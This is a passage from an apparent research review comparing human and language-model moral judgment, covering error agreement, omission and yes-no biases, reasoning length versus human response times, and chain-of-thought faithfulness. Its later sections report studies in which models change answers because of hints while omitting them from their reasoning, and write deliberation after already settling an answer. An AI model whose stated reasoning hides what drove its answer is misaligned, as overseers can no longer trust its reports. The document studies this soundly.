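Suppose people err on 30% of moral cases and a model errs on 40%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the cases and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so chance agreement is 0.54. If they actually agree on 0.70 of the cases,

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35

The table shows what this means for 100 cases.

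| | Expected by chance (fictitious) | Observed (fictitious) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 50 |
| Only people err | 18 | 10 |
| Only the model errs | 28 | 20 |
| Both err | 12 | 20 |

A κ of 0 means that the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often. With these error rates, κ could not exceed 0.78 even if the model repeated every human error, because the model also errs on ten other cases.

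Geirhos and colleagues interpret a positive κ as a sign of similar strategies, but κ can also be positive because some cases are hard for everybody. For example, people and the model might make no errors on 50 of the 100 cases and err independently on the rest, people 60% of the time and the model 80%. The overall error rates would still be 30% and 40%, but people and the model would now agree on 78 cases. κ would be 0.52 for all 100 cases and 0 for the hard cases alone.

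Moral errors seem to cluster in this way. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that the form of a question affected a model's answer most when the model was nearly undecided about the dilemma, and hardly at all when it clearly favored one side. People and a model could therefore make errors on the same dilemmas simply because both are undecided about them. A researcher should compare errors among dilemmas that are about equally divisive.

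Kappa also ignores the direction of an error. If one respondent wrongly favors doing nothing and another wrongly favors acting, the formula counts this as agreement.

### The biases towards inaction and "no"

Research on moral biases in models seems mostly to have compared the average size of each bias, not the cases in which it appears. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) made this comparison in four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models either advised on the decision or answered as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

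Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and here the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, and the models usually preferred not to act. People often prefer this too, but the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing.

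A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". Suppose you are in an important meeting and your roommate needs help. If the question is "Do you leave the meeting to help?", "no" means staying. If it is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", "no" means leaving. Someone who prefers inaction will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while someone with a bias towards "no" will answer "no" to both.

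In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to separate the two biases and found both in most of the models. In the third study, with 491 people, they replicated both biases in models with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the sizes. The difference between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. On questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but that helps many people, people and models chose the altruistic option this often:

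| | Altruism requires acting | Altruism requires doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 50% |
| Models, on average | about 50% | 99.25% |

The models' preferences for altruism and for inaction must be about equally strong, since they cancel out when they conflict. Averaged over the two columns, the models chose inaction about 75% of the time and the altruistic option about 75% of the time, while both figures are about 50% for people. A study that used only questions where altruism requires acting would have found that models and people behave alike.

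Answering "no" to both questions about the meeting is an error on the first definition, whatever the respondent's moral views, because the two questions describe the same choice. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so preferring inaction is an error only if the respondent rejects that distinction.

### One name for several biases

Huang tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. A model may answer "no" because of a bias toward the word itself, toward the option's position in the prompt, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these biases, Huang changed "approve" to "oppose", reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang also varied the models' reasoning settings, for a total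 of more than 1.35 million trials.

The table gives the results for three models with reasoning turned off. An apparent bias of −0.91 means the model was 91 percentage points less likely to favor a course of action when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. The last column shows the bias towards approving or agreeing when the labels are A and B.

| Model | Apparent bias | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Pull towards affirming |
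|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models were biased towards a word and a position, though some of their answers were unusable. Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test but had a strong tendency to affirm. This tendency depended on how Huang reversed the question. When he rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the estimate fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero.

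Reasoning before answering reduced Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes-no bias by 0.70, but a low level of reasoning increased GPT-5.4 mini's from 0.01 to 0.19. So even among models, the term "yes-no bias" covers several effects with different triggers.

Much of the models' bias towards "no" probably has little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" on survey-style questions, whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, labelling the answers "yes" and "no" instead of A and B increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Human survey respondents are better known for the opposite tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes.

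Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The models committed to one side 97.5% of the time, and their decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the acceptability ratings they gave on numerical scales. This suggests that the bias mostly enters when a model turns its decision into "yes" or "no". If so, the bias counts against judgment match on yes/no questions, but it is poor evidence against the claim that a model weighs intentions and outcomes as people do.

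The preference for inaction is similarly hard to define. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes omission bias from *status quo bias*, a preference for the current state of affairs, and cites experiments that separated the two in people. Keeping a job involves both, since it requires no action and changes nothing.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) better separates a preference for inaction from a preference for the current state. In one of its 218 pairs of scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. A friend who knows how to euthanize it is waiting for the driver's word in the first version and is about to go ahead in the second. If a model advises the driver to do nothing in both versions, the deer stays alive in the first and dies in the second, so the model can't simply be favoring the current state.

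Eight models did nothing in both versions of between 6.3% and 55% of scenarios. In each model family that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had the lower rate. For example, the rate was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it showed the opposite bias in 22.7% of scenarios, where it intervened in both versions. If errors were counted without regard to direction, those scenarios would count as a match with a person who did nothing both times.

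However, doing nothing always means answering "no" in these scenarios, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction. The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 12% on the rest. The study had no human participants, so its results can't show whether the larger models are more like people or just less biased.

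### Whether post-training causes the biases

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and answering "no", while the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots. Centaur's result shows that additional training doesn't always produce them. Perhaps the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious ones.

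This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single family of models. A pretrained model has not learned to answer questions as a chatbot has, and if its answers were close to random, it would show no bias. To rule this out, researchers would need to confirm that its answers vary sensibly between dilemmas. Repeating the comparison with other model families would also help. Lee and colleagues leave the effects of training to future work.

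If the conclusion is right, the omission bias of models differs from that of people in origin as well as size, because it comes from a kind of training that no human participant has gone through. Different situations also seem to trigger it, since people showed little sign of it in the everyday dilemmas, where models still had it strongly. People and models share an omission bias only in the sense that both sometimes favor inaction more than the outcomes warrant, and very different processes could produce that pattern.

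### Could models learn shared biases from text?

A model's bias might come from imitation even if it has the same size and triggers as the human one. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, and note that models may absorb such judgments from human text. A model could do so without having whatever reaction to machines leads people to blame driverless cars.

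One reply is to test new cases, such as the everyday dilemmas, although a model may have read the forum they came from. As with correct answers, new cases guard against memorized verdicts, but a model could still answer them from a general pattern it has learned, such as that people forgive those who merely let something happen.

Comparing a model before and after post-training can also help explain the general pattern. A bias learned from ordinary text should already be present after pretraining. The omission bias apparently wasn't, which counts against the idea that Llama learned it from text. But this doesn't make a shared process much more likely, because post-training could have produced the bias without one. Developers may have taught the model to be cautious, or the people who rated its answers may have passed on their own preference for inaction. In the second case, the model would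 still have copied a human bias, but from ratings instead of text.

A better test would use an explanation of the human bias to predict where it should disappear. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of the omission bias in people, found that participants judged behavior as more immoral the more they thought it was intentional and the more they thought it caused the harm. These are only associations, but they suggest that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions partly because they see the acts as more intentional.

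Suppose Grace puts poison in her friend's coffee in one version of a story, and in another she watches the friend mistake poison for sugar and keeps quiet. People may condemn the act much more than the silence if they aren't told what she wanted, but the gap should narrow if they're told in both versions that she wanted her friend dead. A researcher would first have to confirm this in people. A model that had only learned that doing nothing is safer should show the same gap whether or not it was told what Grace wanted.

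The second finding can matter much more than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher again starts with a probability of 0.20 that the process is shared. She expects a model to show omission bias with probability 0.90 if it shares the human process and 0.60 if it doesn't, since post-training could also produce the bias. Finding the bias raises her estimate only to 0.27. She expects the gap to narrow as predicted with probability 0.70 if the process is shared and 0.15 if the model has only learned to be cautious. If the gap does narrow, her estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.64.

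The narrowing would be direct evidence of factor match, because it would show that stating Grace's wishes changes the model's judgments in the same direction as people's. Whether it also supports process match depends on the rival explanation. Learned caution predicts that the gap will stay the same, so narrowing would be strong evidence against it. But a model that predicts typical readers' responses well would probably narrow the gap too. If that is the rival, 0.15 is far too low, and the narrowing would hardly change the estimate.

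## Comparing human response times with the length of model reasoning

A model that predicts typical readers well can match their verdicts, factor weights and even mistakes. Response times provide a different kind of evidence because they depend on the work a person does between reading a story and answering. Suppose people take longer to judge Grace's accident than a deliberate poisoning, and a model also reasons at greater length about the accident. This similarity might support process match because it concerns how they reach a verdict. But two very different systems can both take longer on the same case for many reasons.

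### Seconds and tokens

A person's response time runs from when a case appears on the screen to when they click. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, it includes perception, reading, attention, deliberation and the movement of the hand. If someone takes 12 seconds over Grace's story, perhaps eight go on reading and one on clicking, which leaves three for deliberation. Reading can easily take up most of the time. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) timed people on short descriptions of everyday events and found that text length correlated with response time at 0.67. Researchers therefore keep the texts equally long or remove the effect of length statistically.

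Researchers compare human response times with the number of tokens a model writes, because a model's computation time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* points out. Counting tokens works for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write intermediate reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A model makes one pass through its layers for each token, so the length of the trace shows roughly how many passes it made before answering. A model that immediately answers with a single digit makes one pass to produce it, whether the story is easy or hard.

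Models split text into tokens differently, and some are wordier than others, so 500 tokens from one model can't be compared with 500 from another. Researchers instead test whether the cases that take people longer than usual also get longer traces than usual. They normally take logarithms first, so that a doubling counts the same whether it is from 5 seconds to 10 or from 300 tokens to 600.

### Inferring process from speed in people

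Response times are hard to interpret even in studies of humans alone. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene, Sommerville and colleagues timed people's answers to moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved harming someone up close, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. On these, answers that approved of the harm took longer on average than answers that rejected it. Greene and colleagues inferred that people who approved had to overcome an initial emotional response.

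McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, analyzed the same data dilemma by dilemma. The difference in response times came from a few of Greene's dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the proposed action, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. It disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded.

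In an invented example, 100 people judge two dilemmas. On the hard one, 50 approve and 50 disapprove, and all of them take 6 seconds. On the easy one, all 100 disapprove in 3 seconds. Approvals then take 6 seconds on average, while disapprovals take (50 × 6 + 100 × 3) / 150 = 4 seconds. Approving looks slower only because all the approvals came from the hard dilemma, where both answers took 6 seconds.

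Baron and Gürçay (2017), in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests of the sequential two-systems model of moral judgment*, dealt with a more general version of the problem. People are usually slow to give an answer that is unusual for them or for the dilemma, because they tend to give it only when the decision was close. Baron and Gürçay estimated each person's tendency to give utilitarian answers, which accept a harm to prevent a greater one, and each dilemma's tendency to elicit the opposite. If these are A and D, the statistical model they used is

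log[P(utilitarian) / P(not utilitarian)] = A − D

When A equals D, each answer has a probability of one half, so neither is rarer than the other. If people reach utilitarian answers by correcting an earlier intuition, those answers should still be slower at this point, but they were not slower across 26 data sets.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that experimenters can choose which answer will be faster. In games where people divided money, changing the amounts made selfish choices faster than generous ones, slower, or equally fast. People took longer to decide when they valued the options about equally than when they clearly preferred one. None of these patterns requires two processes, though dual-process theory has other evidence behind it.

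If people are slow to judge Grace's accident, it could be because sympathy for her competes with horror at the death, or only because the case is close. A model that also writes more about the accident would match their slower responses whichever explanation is right.

### Trace length and response time on non-moral problems

The current debate started with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). The study gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven tasks: arithmetic with numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and puzzles that require inferring how one colored grid turns into another. None of the problems were moral cases. The main model was DeepSeek-R1.

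Davidson reports that the correlation between trace length and average response time within tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the mean as 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks, it gives the correlation between the averages as 0.97, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points, with easy arithmetic at one end and the grid puzzles at the other.

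Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, says in an MIT News article that the convergence is striking because nobody designs these models to solve problems as people do. According to the article, her team still wants to know whether models represent information as the brain does, and how models and brains turn those representations into solutions.

Arthur extended the comparison to abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose whether he had more likely jumped up in front of everyone or had his phone ring during a performance. Abductive reasoning is closer to moral judgment than arithmetic is, since working out what Grace believed from hints in a story also requires finding the best explanation. A syllogism can look hard because of its form,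 and a model might have learned to write more whenever it sees that form. Arthur argues that abductive problems offer no such cue.

The experiment had 120 participants and 160 items. With text length controlled, the correlations between human response times and the length of model reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People got 82.5% right when DeepSeek-R1 was right and 47.8% when it was wrong. But DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model instructed to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. So part of the similarity may not depend on reasoning training.

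### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published the study, printed three letters criticizing it, with a reply to each.

In *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes*, Dujmović objects that similar patterns of behavior do not show that two systems use the same algorithm. According to Hu and Wang, he makes the point by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, for example, but we can't learn how an engine works from a bird's travel times. De Varda's team replied that the correlation is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining and that their claim concerned the rational level, not the algorithmic one. Davidson develops this defense by explaining that two systems that differ internally can distribute effort similarly if each adapts to the structure of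 the task. The reply protects the original finding but gives up any claim that humans and models use the same process, which is the claim that matters for moral cognition.

The second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* by Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, questions whether trace length reflects work at all. They varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public, and accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems like 2 + 2. They concluded that the model might have learned how much text to write for each type of problem without needing the text to solve it. De Varda's team replied that traces are linked to accuracy and grow with several kinds of complexity, even if the model writes some text for even the simplest sums.

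Hu and Wang tested this further with two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. Trace length correlated with response time about equally well at all three settings. But the settings barely changed trace length, and almost not at all for arithmetic, and Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails. Their Bayes factors of about 0.42 are also inconclusive, since they mean the data were only 2.4 times as likely if effort had no effect on the correlation as if it had one. They interpret the setting as a ceiling on length, with training determining how much of it a model uses on each problem. This may be right, but an experiment that hardly changed the lengths can't establish it.

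Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared problems that differed in one respect, such as whether the solver has to carry a ten, and the harder version produced the longer reasoning trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same contrast. A model that had learned one standard length for arithmetic would not produce these differences, but a model that had learned to write out each step of a sum might, because carrying adds a written step regardless of how people do the sum in their heads.

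Training does seem to affect how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracks human response times. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies *distilled* models, which developers train to copy the traces of a stronger model. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the stronger models, which learned from rewards for correct answers, and 0.34 for the models that copied them. This counts against the idea that copying long demonstrations produces the match with people. It doesn't make a shared procedure much more likely, since rewards for correct answers could teach any system to use more tokens on problems that need them.

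In the third letter, *"Thinking traces" in large reasoning models*, Hu suggests that the traces may be performative. The text affects what the model writes next, but it might not represent the computation that decides the answer. The reply was that a trace's length can track how much thinking a problem requires even if the trace isn't faithful, just as a person's mumbling could reveal how long a sum takes without describing the method.

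Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* provides some evidence that trace length can overstate how much work a decision took. Goodfire inferred a model's current answer from its internal activations while it was still writing, and often found that the model kept writing out deliberation when its activations indicated that it had already settled on an answer. This happened especially early in the reasoning and on easier tasks. But padding that occurs mainly on easy problems would narrow the gap in trace length between easy and hard problems, so it would weaken the correlation with human response times instead of creating it. Hu's objection is stronger if models also pad problems that merely look hard.

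### Judging hateful posts

Davidson's experiment comes closest to making this comparison for moral judgments. It uses the response times of the 1,854 people described earlier, who judged pairs of invented social media posts. Davidson gave the same pairs to six reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Gemma 4, Kimi-VL and Qwen 3.5. Unlike the earlier studies, this one set the difficulty in advance. A pair is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, because the slur is enough to decide between them. It is harder when both posts contain the same slur or neither contains any, because the decision then depends on other features.

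People took 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models' reasoning was 51% (Gemini) to 306% (Qwen) longer. The pairs have no correct answer, but these models got most of their rewards for problems that have one, so the result shows that longer reasoning on harder cases carries over to a new type of task. Davidson concedes that the models may have learned a general tendency to write more about ambiguous comparisons.

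How closely the length of model reasoning matched human response times depends on how one groups the decisions. The last column shows the highest correlation one could expect given the noise in the human times. For single pairs, this maximum is an estimate based on the main effects of the features Davidson varied.

| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Correlation, across models | Approximate limit |
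|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | about 27,000 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Pairs with the same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pairs with the same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging removes noise. The features Davidson varied explain about 6.6% of the variation in single response times, after adjustment for each person's pace and for practice. Even a perfect measure of their effect would therefore correlate with single times at only √0.066 ≈ 0.26. Now suppose a researcher averages 100 decisions of equal difficulty. The variance due to everything else shrinks to a hundredth, and the correlation becomes

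√[0.066 / (0.066 + 0.934/100)] ≈ 0.94

This works only if the decisions in a group are similar. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between about 0.14 and 0.19.

The grouped correlations are legitimate evidence that people and models find the same kinds of comparison hard. They say little about any one decision, because grouping by slur averages away the topic, the author, the replies and whatever the individual participant was thinking. What remains is mostly one dimension, the gap in offensiveness between the two posts. A system that simply wrote more as the gap narrowed would do very well on 28 averages. (The correlations don't come only from pairs with identical slurs. Without those, they were still 0.72 to 0.88.)

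A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly each system reacts. People took 26% longer to choose between a homophobic and a racist post than between the posts in pairs with the widest gap, while Grok wrote more than ten times as much. Similar patterns of effort also don't guarantee similar verdicts. On the 20% of pairs where a model wrote the most, it chose the same post as the participant 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people might agree no more often on such pairs, but this can't be checked because only one person judged each pair.

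Davidson's explanation is that both people and models use the slur as a shortcut and turn to other features when it doesn't decide the case. Some of Gemini's summaries of its reasoning fit this. They mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases with matching slurs and 78% of the others. The shortcut hypothesis is more specific about process than "hard cases take longer", but the summaries may be rationalizations, and Davidson had no comparable record of what the human participants considered.

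Model uncertainty could also explain the timing more simply. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* analyzes nearly four million human response times. People took longer when Centaur, a model that writes no reasoning trace, spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible answers. If a model has learned from human text which questions divide people, its uncertainty alone could predict which ones people answer slowly. A reasoning model might then write more whenever it is uncertain, and so match human response times without deliberating as people do.

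### Persistence on the same problem

A comparison across problems can also hide opposite behavior by humans and models on individual problems. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed the data de Varda's team released. Wang separates *difficulty registration* (whether harder problems get more effort) from *deliberation allocation* (how a system distributes further work once it has met a difficulty).

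On the grid puzzles, the models wrote more about the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, so people who failed had often stopped early. The models' correct attempts, by contrast, were about a fifth shorter than their incorrect ones.

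People's behavior here is consistent with weighing the likely benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further calculation helped more. Wang suggests that models may keep expecting progress for longer than people do, or that training may have rewarded long answers for their own sake. In the grid puzzles, incorrect traces contained more expressions like "wait" and "actually" than correct traces of similar length.

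The contrast is clear for the grid puzzles and less so elsewhere. On intuitive reasoning, the estimates pointed the same way as for the grid puzzles, but the human difference was not significant on its own. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the two groups separately, and each model had made only five to eight errors. The data also include only one run per model on each problem. They do not identify participants, so the human pattern might arise because careful people both take longer and succeed more often, even if no individual persists longer when an attempt is going well.

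Wang's method needs correct answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to Grace's story, but it shows why the earlier correlations can't settle whether people and reasoning models reach their answers in the same way. There is now good evidence that both are sensitive to difficulty in these tasks. The grid puzzles suggest that they respond to difficulty in different ways, and the timing data don't show that they follow the same steps.

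### A discriminating test with moral dilemmas

Showing that models write more about divisive dilemmas would add little evidence, because almost any account of the models predicts it. A better test would limit the time for deliberation and measure how the verdicts change.

People under cognitive load may judge an action more by its outcome than they usually do. One explanation is that people register the harm quickly and need more time to take the actor's innocent belief into account. If a model works the same way, stopping its reasoning early should also shift its judgments towards the outcome. If stopping early only makes the model less certain, its answers should become noisier without shifting towards the outcome.

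A researcher could write several hundred new stories like Grace's, varying belief and outcome independently and keeping the length of the text constant. Some participants would answer in their own time and others under a deadline. Wang proposes randomly assigning models to different token budgets, running each problem several times, and using a standard way to get an answer when the budget runs out. The same procedure would work here. The researcher would have to check that the budgets shorten the traces, because the effort settings in Hu and Wang's study mostly did not. The table shows possible results, starting from the invented weights used earlier.

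| Respondent (fictitious) | Weight of belief | Weight of outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no deadline | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| People, short deadline | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Model, full reasoning | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Model cut short, if the outcome registers first | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Model cut short, if its answers only become noisier | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the model answers at random a fifth of the time, so both weights fall by a fifth and their ratio stays the same. The two accounts therefore predict different ratios, even though their predictions match for every unhurried judgment and might match for which stories are hard.

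The human half of the experiment has to come first, because if a deadline doesn't change how much weight people give to the outcome and the belief, there is no human effect to compare with the model's. The prompt should also not mention hurry, because a model that is good at predicting people could then imitate a hurried reader. Without that cue, a model that predicts ordinary readers would not be expected to give the outcome more weight when its trace is short. If it did, that would be evidence that the outcome enters the judgment before the belief does, in the model as in people. If the weighting didn't change at all, the model might have reached its answer before writing anything, and varying the length of its trace would then not reveal the steps.

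## Using written reasoning as evidence of how a judgment was reached

The content of a trace seems to be better evidence of process than its length, but its value depends on the trace's *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the answer. If a model writes that Grace did not know about the poison and then excuses her, we can conclude that it excused her because she did not know only if the trace is faithful. A model can write a sensible reason that had no effect on its rating, and may also omit one that had a large effect.

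### Traces, summaries and later explanations

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so anything in the trace could have affected the rating, though a given sentence may have had no effect. Models without reasoning training write a similar trace when prompted to think step by step.

Some companies keep the trace private and show a summary of it. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, with criteria for good reasoning written by experts in moral philosophy. It scores the actual traces of models whose parameters are public, but for closed models it mostly has to use generated summaries, which it treats as a kind of self-report. The summary isn't part of the model's input when it answers, so it can't have affected the judgment. The summary may also leave out reasons that were in the trace.

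An explanation requested after a judgment can't have affected it. The explanation may still describe accurately how the model reached the judgment, but the model could also have produced it by generating reasons that make the judgment sensible, as it would when explaining someone else's. It is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

### Checking whether the text mentions what changed the judgment

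The most common test of faithfulness changes one feature of the prompt, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions that feature. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's guess at the answer, or worked examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their step-by-step reasoning gave other justifications.

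Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

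Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended this test to 12 reasoning models with public parameters or from open families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

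Young also classified the same traces another way, by searching for keywords and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
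| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A faithfulness rate depends on the test as well as the model. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the models looked almost perfectly faithful by keyword search but faithful about half the time when Claude judged the traces. A trace that merely mentions the professor satisfies the keyword search, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The wording of hints may matter too. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's, a difference Young attributes partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment.

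The final answer usually reveals much less about what influenced a model than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, only the trace mentioned the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the trace nor the answer did. Young calls a similar gap suppression, but his prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

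Grace's false belief is a poor feature to use for this test. It is so central to the story that it will appear in almost any trace, even if the rating depends on something else. The outcome is more informative. Suppose a model rates the accident 2.0 and the neutral act 1.0, but writes both times that only Grace's intentions matter. A single pair of ratings could differ by chance, so the researcher should run each version many times. If the difference persists, the outcome is affecting the rating, and the traces are unfaithful about that.

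Careful reading of the traces cannot replace this test. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read models' moral reasoning noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error.

### Predicting other judgments from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with hints only work on models that fall for hints, which better models do less often. (Young's models still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model.) They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. Five other models predict those answers with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation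 provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found average gains of 0.11 to 0.37. These gains show that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. Using traces instead of explanations led to the same conclusion.

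The explanations were least useful for moral cases. The gain was 0.43 for predictions about diabetes but only 0.06 for Moral Machine dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

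A more direct method is to ask the model what would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes asking a model to edit a case so that its answer would flip, then presenting the edited case in a new conversation, where the original answer can't influence the new one. A model that excused Grace might edit the case so that she knew about the poison. If its rating then rises, its claim that her knowledge would change the answer has passed a test. A drastic edit, such as making Grace a serial killer, would also pass but reveal little. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with the evidence people marked as important.

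### Checking whether the judgment depends on the text

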